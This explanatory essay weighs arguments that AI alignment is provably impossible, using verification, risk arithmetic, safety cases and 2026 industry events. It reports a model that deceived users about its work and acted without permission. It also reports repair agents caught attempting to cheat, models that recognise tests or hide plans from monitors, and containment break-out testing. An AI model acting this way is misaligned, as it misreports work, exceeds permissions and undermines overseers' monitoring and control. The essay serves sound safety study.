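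Hardware is a weak point too. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the hardware's physical properties. Tegmark and Omohundro mention a chip with a hidden component that slowly charges up when the chip carries out a rare instruction and eventually gives an attacker access. They want sensors that provably detect tampering, but such a proof would need a model of every physical attack.

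Recent progress is mainly in writing proofs. Several projects in 2026 used seL4 to test whether language models can do work that took its developers years. *PROMISE* (2026) tries to prove 223 seL4 theorems automatically and counts only proofs that Isabelle/HOL accepts. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026) also applies language models to seL4. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) gives an example in which two reasoning models failed to prove that a certain exchange of access rights never leaves the kernel with a reference to something that no longer exists. Both models identified the context but misapplied a standard proof method.

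These results may understate what the latest models can do, since *PROMISE* used models such as GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4.1. Failed proofs are fairly harmless, because the checker rejects them. But better proof-writing improves only the verifier. An AI system that can prove any true theorem still needs someone to supply a correct specification and world model.

Tegmark and Omohundro accept that nobody knows how to specify "don't harm humans" and recommend starting with easier properties, for example that nobody can log in to a computer without a valid password. Such proofs would be valuable and would make some attacks by AI systems much harder, but they wouldn't make the AI systems themselves aligned.

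### The order to disobey

Roman Yampolskiy argues in *On Controllability of AI* that people can't fully control an advanced AI system. He distinguishes four kinds of control with the example of a passenger telling a self-driving car to stop. Under *explicit* control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway. Under *implicit* control, it stops at the first safe place. Under *aligned* control, it works out that the passenger probably needs a toilet and drives to the next service station. Under *delegated* control, it stops at a gym without waiting for an order, because it has decided that the passenger needs exercise.

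His proof that explicit control is impossible uses the order "Disobey!" If the system obeys this order, it disobeys, and if it disobeys, it has done what the order said. Either way, it has failed to follow an order.

The reasoning is sound, but as Brcic and Yampolskiy accept, it applies equally to humans. It shows that nothing can follow every order if some orders contradict each other. A system could still follow every order that is possible to follow and ask for clarification about the rest, which is presumably what anyone giving orders would want.

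Yampolskiy's broader argument, which doesn't depend on the paradox, is that people who keep control can give harmful orders, while people who let the machine decide are no longer in control. This is a real dilemma, but it doesn't prove misalignment. A taxi passenger chooses the destination, lets the driver steer, and usually gets what she wants. If people want to keep certain decisions for themselves, that wish is part of the intended objective, and an aligned system would respect it.

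He adds that even if a safe system were possible, nobody could prove that it was safe. *On Controllability of AI* supports this with another researcher's intuition that proving any non-trivial property of an extremely complex system is most likely impossible. The security proofs for the seL4 kernel are evidence against that intuition, because they hold however complex the programs running on the kernel are. A proof can be manageable if the property depends on a small, well-designed part of the system. The intuition is more convincing for a property like "serves human interests", which depends on nearly everything the system does.

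### Who has to prove what?

Yampolskiy points out that nobody has published a proof, or even a rigorous argument, that the control problem is solvable in principle. He thinks the burden of proof lies with those who say it is solvable. Remmelt Ellen took the same view while debating self-maintaining machines under *the control problem unsolved or unsolvable*, and compared a critic's unsupported assumption to dividing by zero.

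The burden of proof depends on what people are trying to decide. The lack of a proof that AI is controllable is a reason for caution in building it, but it isn't evidence that control is impossible. Similarly, an engineer who says her bridge is safe has to show it, and so does someone who says no bridge could ever cross the river. If neither succeeds, the engineer shouldn't open her bridge to traffic, even though a safe bridge may be possible.

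Yampolskiy's opponents largely agree with him on the practical question. Dalrymple and colleagues want developers of sufficiently risky systems to be responsible for showing that those systems are safe. Tegmark and Omohundro compare this to the rule that a drug company must satisfy a regulator before it sells a new medicine.

Pessimism about AI doesn't require believing that alignment is impossible either. Eliezer Yudkowsky expects that advanced AI built with current methods would kill everyone, but he writes in *AGI Ruin* (2022), "None of this is about anything being impossible in principle." He thinks that if people had a textbook from a hundred years in the future containing all the simple ideas that work, they could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months.

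He argues that scientists usually have time to solve hard problems by trying repeatedly, but if the first sufficiently powerful misaligned system kills everyone, there is no second attempt. No theorem about Turing machines supports or refutes this argument. Whether he is right depends on how dangerous the first failure would be and how much people can learn from weaker systems beforehand.

### A prize for an impossibility proof

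A post by jeffs proposes a $10 million prize for a proof that alignment is impossible. Its title refers to the Manhattan Project, whose scientists calculated whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere and concluded that it wouldn't. If they had found that it would, jeffs argues, governments would have had an overwhelming reason to stop, and a proof about AI might have the same effect.

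Several commenters doubted this. One imagined the head of an AI company telling a senator that the proof's assumptions didn't apply to the company's systems. Another pointed out that people need only one aligned system, so the proof would have to show that nobody can verify *any* capable, aligned system. Even then, a developer might go ahead after deciding that a system was 99.9 per cent likely to be safe. The commenter added that if the world agreed never to launch an AI system without a proof, campaigners for caution would already have mostly won.

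Others asked why only a proof of impossibility should win the prize, and jeffs agreed that a proof of possibility should win it too. The commenters also disagreed about whether anyone could define "alignment" and "AGI" precisely enough for either proof.

In a later comment, jeffs suggested the narrower question of whether a computer, given an AI system's design, parameters and training history, can extract the complete criteria that will govern its actions for all possible inputs. If the question is taken literally, the answer is yes, because the design and parameters already determine how the system responds to each input, apart from any random choices. A useful version would have to ask for criteria that people can understand, and would also have to define "understand".

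## Does it matter if alignment can only be nearly perfect?

Nobody can yet guarantee that a highly capable AI system will never go wrong, so people have to decide how much risk to accept. Yampolskiy would accept almost none. In a passage quoted by the writer Claire Berlinski, he concludes that people can hope for safer AI but not for AI that is 100 per cent safe, and that being merely safer is "not a sufficient level of safety" when humanity's survival is at stake. Airlines can make flying safer by studying crashes, but nobody would be left to study a mistake that killed everyone.

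The usual reply is that no technology meets this standard. Bridges collapse and vaccines occasionally harm people. Even a ban on advanced AI would leave some chance of someone building it in secret, so people can only compare risks and reduce them. Yampolskiy partly agrees, writing in the same paper that researchers can make AI safer "in proportion to our efforts" and recommending that limited moratoriums and partial bans be considered.

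A system can also be imperfect without being catastrophic. Noema's *Human-Compatible AI* points out that machines could get most moral dilemmas wrong without doing humanity catastrophic harm. Suppose a system does something its users didn't want in one action out of 1,000, one in 10,000 of these mistakes would be catastrophic if nobody stopped it, and safeguards miss one in 100 of the catastrophic ones. The chance of catastrophe is then one in a billion per action, although the system is far from perfectly aligned. The weak point is the safeguards' failure rate, which engineers might measure on honest mistakes and which could be much higher for a system that hides what it is doing.

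### A million chances of one in a million

If each consequential action has the same chance p of causing a catastrophe, independently of the others, the chance of at least one catastrophe in n actions is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Actions | p = 1 in a million | p = 1 in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 0.01% |
| 1 million | 63% | 0.1% |
| 10 million | 99.995% | 1% |
| 1 billion | Practically certain | 63% |

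A million copies of a model, each taking one consequential action a day, would take a million such actions daily. To keep the total risk at 1 per cent over a trillion actions, the risk per action, p, would have to be about one in 100 trillion.

Over unlimited time, the chance of escaping catastrophe goes to zero for any constant p, however small. The same is true of every constant risk, so this isn't a strong argument for Yampolskiy's standard. An asteroid like the one that killed the dinosaurs hits the Earth roughly once in 100 million years, so another impact is practically certain over unlimited time. The size of the risk over the next century is more useful for deciding what to do.

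### Risks that shrink

The chance of catastrophe might also fall as time passes. Let pₜ be the chance of a catastrophe at step t, given that none has happened before. The chance of never having one is

(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)…

If pₜ is 0.001/t², the chance of failure is one in 1,000 at the first step, one in 4,000 at the second and one in 100,000 at the tenth. Over all steps, these chances add up to about 0.0016, so the chance of never failing is about 99.8 per cent.

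If every pₜ is below one, the probability of surviving for ever is positive exactly when the pₜ add up to a finite number. Because 1 − p is never more than e⁻ᵖ, the chance of surviving n steps is at most e^(−p₁ − … − pₙ), which goes to zero if the sum grows without limit. If the sum is finite, the chances after some step add up to less than a half, so the chance of a catastrophe after that step is also less than a half. Each of the finitely many earlier steps leaves some chance of survival, so the probability of surviving for ever is positive.

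A catastrophe can be certain to happen eventually even if its chance at each step, pₜ, falls towards zero. If pₜ is 0.001/t, for example, the sum of the chances grows without limit, so a catastrophe will eventually happen with probability one. But the sum grows so slowly that the risk over the first million steps is only 1.4 per cent, and reaching 50 per cent would take a number of steps with about 301 digits. A finite sum can be much worse in practice. If the chances add up to 10, surviving for ever is possible, but the probability is less than one in 22,000.

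### What could make the risk fall?

The chance of failure can fall without anybody improving the system if it partly reflects uncertainty about a fixed fact, such as whether the system has a flaw. Suppose a system has a 99 per cent probability of being perfectly aligned and a 1 per cent probability of having a flaw that causes a catastrophe in one action out of 1,000. The chance of catastrophe in the first action is one in 100,000. A flawed system would almost certainly fail within 10,000 actions, so after 10,000 actions without a catastrophe, the chance of one in the next action is about one in 2 billion. Before the system has taken any actions, the chance that it will ever fail is 1 per cent.

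This example assumes, contrary to the existence claim, that a perfectly aligned system is possible. It also assumes that the flaw takes effect at random, unlike the rule in Arvan's example that keeps a model honest until it gains power.

Repairs are another way to reduce the risk, but they depend on finding failures, and people can learn only from failures they survive.

Some researchers think there will be enough attempts to get alignment right. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, published in March 2026, Jan Leike of Anthropic says that developers can improve safeguards step by step along with their models. Adrià Garriga-Alonso argues that "we can fail at it many times and still be OK", because progress is smooth and no new model will suddenly gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. The same article reports that David Dalrymple lowered his estimate of the chance that AI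 causes human extinction from 40–50 per cent to 5–8 per cent. Yudkowsky still fears that there won't be time for enough attempts.

The July attack on Hugging Face gives some support to both sides. OpenAI survived the failure and changed its practices, but the failure showed that its containment was weaker than it had thought. A few days after the attack, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described trouble with another model, which was built to work on long tasks. Existing tests had missed new kinds of failure that appeared when staff began using the model. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and monitoring based on what it had learned, then restored limited access.

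Other trends push the risk up. If repairs cut the risk per action by 90 per cent a year while the number of actions grows tenfold, the yearly risk stays about the same, and its sum over the years grows without limit. OpenAI notes that long-running models have more opportunities to do something unwanted. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) ("OpenAI proposes limits and safeguards for superintelligence") reports that OpenAI has also found that monitoring becomes harder as models become more capable. So nobody has shown that the yearly risk will fall fast enough for its sum to be finite, or even for the total risk to stay small for a century.

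### Copies with the same flaw

The calculation with a constant p assumes that actions are independent of one another. But copies of one model share its parameters, so a flaw in one is usually present in all of them.

Suppose a million copies of an AI system each take one action, and each action has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe. If the copies fail independently, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 63 per cent. If they all fail together or not at all, the chance is one in a million, but a failure would mean a million catastrophes at once. Shared flaws can therefore make any failure much less likely than it would be if the copies failed independently, but far harder to survive. They also undermine "managed misalignment", in which other AI agents are supposed to stop the one that goes wrong.

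Shared flaws can also distort the risk estimate if AI systems help produce it. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that AI researchers with the same parameters, data and training may make more closely related errors than human researchers do. Training also tends to leave in place the errors that human reviewers are least likely to notice. Suppose three studies all find a model safe, and each has a one-in-ten chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three are wrong is one in 1,000. If copies of one model with the same blind spot carried out all three, it could be one in ten. The paper points out that an overall assessment can be wrong if it misjudges how the pieces of evidence are connected, even if each piece is right.

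### How other industries manage without proof

Regulators of dangerous machines usually set a tolerable failure rate and ask for evidence that a design meets it. Under American and European guidance for large airliners, any fault that would cause a catastrophe should have an average probability of about one in a billion or less per flight hour. Regulators derived this figure from the historical rate of about one serious accident per million flight hours. Failures in aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of those accidents, or about one per 10 million hours. Regulators assumed that an airliner has about 100 possible catastrophic faults and divided that rate equally among them.

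No manufacturer could demonstrate this rate by flying. Supporting it with 95 per cent confidence would take about 3 billion hours of random testing without a failure, or more than 340,000 years for one aircraft. Engineers instead combine the measured failure rates of parts with an analysis of the design. If two independent pumps each fail in one hour out of 100,000, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours.

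Software doesn't wear out like a pump, and aviation authorities generally don't accept a calculated failure rate for it. They require a strict process for specifying, writing and checking the code. That process doesn't suit neural networks well, because nobody can trace a network's parameters back to individual requirements.

The tolerable failure rate depends on how much harm a failure would do. American nuclear regulators use a benchmark of one in 10,000 per year for serious damage to a reactor's core, which need not harm anyone outside the plant. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the risk of human extinction from AI at more than 10 per cent within a decade, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*. Spread evenly, that is about 1 per cent a year, or 100 times the reactor benchmark, for a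 far worse event. Hubinger's figure is a personal judgement about AI as a whole, not a measured failure rate, and he thinks the risk from current models is low. But even if his figure is 100 times too high, the risk of extinction would be about the same as the benchmark for reactor damage, and few regulators would accept that from any other industry.

### Safety cases

Many industries require a safety case. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define this as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The standard is explicitly lower than perfection. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) uses "safe enough" to mean that a system doesn't pose unacceptable risk.

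A safety case starts with a main claim, breaks it down into smaller claims, and gives evidence for each. The research organisation Apollo Research will examine claims of this kind at OpenAI, as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*:

- Training did not give the models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
- Strong tests do not get them to try.
- They have not tried during internal use.
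- If they reasoned about subversion, monitors could detect it.

This kind of argument makes it easier to see where a conclusion might be wrong. For example, models that recognise tests weaken the second claim, and models that leave their plans out of their written reasoning weaken the fourth. If a conclusion needs four independent claims and each is 95 per cent likely to be true, the chance that all four are true is only 81 per cent, and the remaining 19 per cent chance of error is far above aviation's one in a billion.

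The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes guidelines that OpenAI set out on 29 September 2026. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star", and said it is hard to make them as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power because each new level of capability brings new complexity. The guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not deployment. They recommend reviewing training data, penalising models that exploit their tests, keeping records that nobody can alter, and automatically pausing a run when a monitor detects serious misbehaviour.

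In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz thinks following all the guidelines would be a great improvement but wouldn't amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. One of his worries is that the guidelines address a list of known risks, and a very capable system might find a way to cause harm that isn't on it.

By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes several layers of protection, so that if one fails, others can prevent or limit harm. The company says it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm" during research, so it trains its most advanced models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out.

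Later that month, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before crossing each limit. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), they warned that even a system designed to follow human intentions could be hard to control if it far exceeded human understanding. If they are right, near-perfect alignment might not be enough for some systems, even if it worked as intended, because people couldn't check what the system was doing.

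### GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. Mowshowitz quotes the Wall Street Journal's report, in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, says the model was worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, in two ways. It was more deceptive and didn't always tell users the truth about what it had or hadn't done. It was also more likely to go ahead with a task without permission, sometimes using outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

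The decision is evidence that a newer model can be less aligned than an older one, so developers can't count on the risk falling with each release. It also shows that tests can catch such a problem in time, at least when the misbehaviour is common enough to appear in them. OpenAI hopes to train the same base model differently and use it for later versions of GPT-6, so it evidently thinks the fault may be fixable.

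Stuart Russell welcomed the cancellation. "I think it's about time," he said in an interview that The Information reported under the headline *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. According to a Ukrainian account of the interview, InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026) ("It is impossible to fully align AI with human interests"), Russell says it is an unattainable goal to build machines that know exactly what people want and are perfectly aligned with them. He used the term "alignment" for this problem in 2014 and now regrets it, because it suggests something engineers can do once and then leave alone.

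He criticizes what he calls the standard model of AI, in which a machine pursues a fixed objective that a person gave it. This works for a laboratory robot that can do little except fetch visitors from the lift, but he thinks it is dangerous for a powerful system in the wider world.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell says he thinks that machines that start out unsure what people want, as in assistance games, could be "provably beneficial" however intelligent they are, so he isn't claiming that mathematics rules out safe AI. In NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*, he says that nobody should release an AI system before demonstrating that it has the necessary safety properties, as with aeroplanes and medicines. Both industries require strong evidence of safety but not perfection.

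### Automated repairs

Anthropic reported more encouraging results in August 2026. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner) describes agents, built on Claude Opus 4.8, that looked for ways to train misbehaviour out of other models. The agents worked on ten failures separately, including deception, flattering users by agreeing with them, and revealing private information.

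The target models were small, with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed a training method, and tried it for about 30 minutes on a single chip. A separate program then scored the trained model on three to five benchmarks by the share of the gap to a perfect score that the method had closed:

gap closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

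A method that raised a score from 0.6 to 0.9, for instance, would close 75 per cent of the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean across the benchmarks, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. The evaluators also rejected methods that made a model noticeably worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

The agents reduced all ten failures, closing between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap. Their best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. On deception they closed 85 per cent on average, against 20 per cent for methods proposed by experienced human researchers. The comparison wasn't equal, because the humans had at most eight hours and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results. As Chen and colleagues acknowledge, choosing the best of about 150 attempts also inflates the agents' score.

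In a more realistic test, Anthropic gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8, from before most of its alignment training. Within 60 hours, Sonnet 5 had closed 65 per cent of the gap, compared with 72 per cent for the released version of Opus 4.8.

These results make it more plausible that repairs can keep up with new models. But if a model originally fails half the time, closing 96 per cent of the gap still leaves it failing in one case out of 50. Reaching one in a billion would take many more rounds. Once failures are rarer than one in a million, a benchmark with a few thousand questions will usually show none, so the agents can't use it to tell which method works better.

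Anthropic concedes that some failures may be too rare or too new for any benchmark, and that it didn't check whether the improvements survive extensive later training on other tasks. The repairers weren't perfectly aligned either. A monitor found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 records of their work (2.4 per cent).

### Why neither result bears on impossibility

GPT-6.1 Astra was one model, trained in one way. The existence claim covers every capable system anyone could build, so no number of failed models can establish it. A general impossibility theorem also can't explain this particular failure, because it would apply equally to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI found to be better aligned.

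Successful repairs can't refute the existence claim either. None of the ten reached a perfect score, and even a perfect score would cover only the situations tested.

In another passage that Berlinski quotes, Yudkowsky says "impossible" can mean that a mathematician has proved from stated axioms that something can't be done, or that a person sees no way to do it. Failures like GPT-6.1 Astra's can make pessimism in the second sense more reasonable, and successful repairs can make it less so. A claim of impossibility in the first sense depends only on whether the proof is valid and its axioms fit the systems in question.
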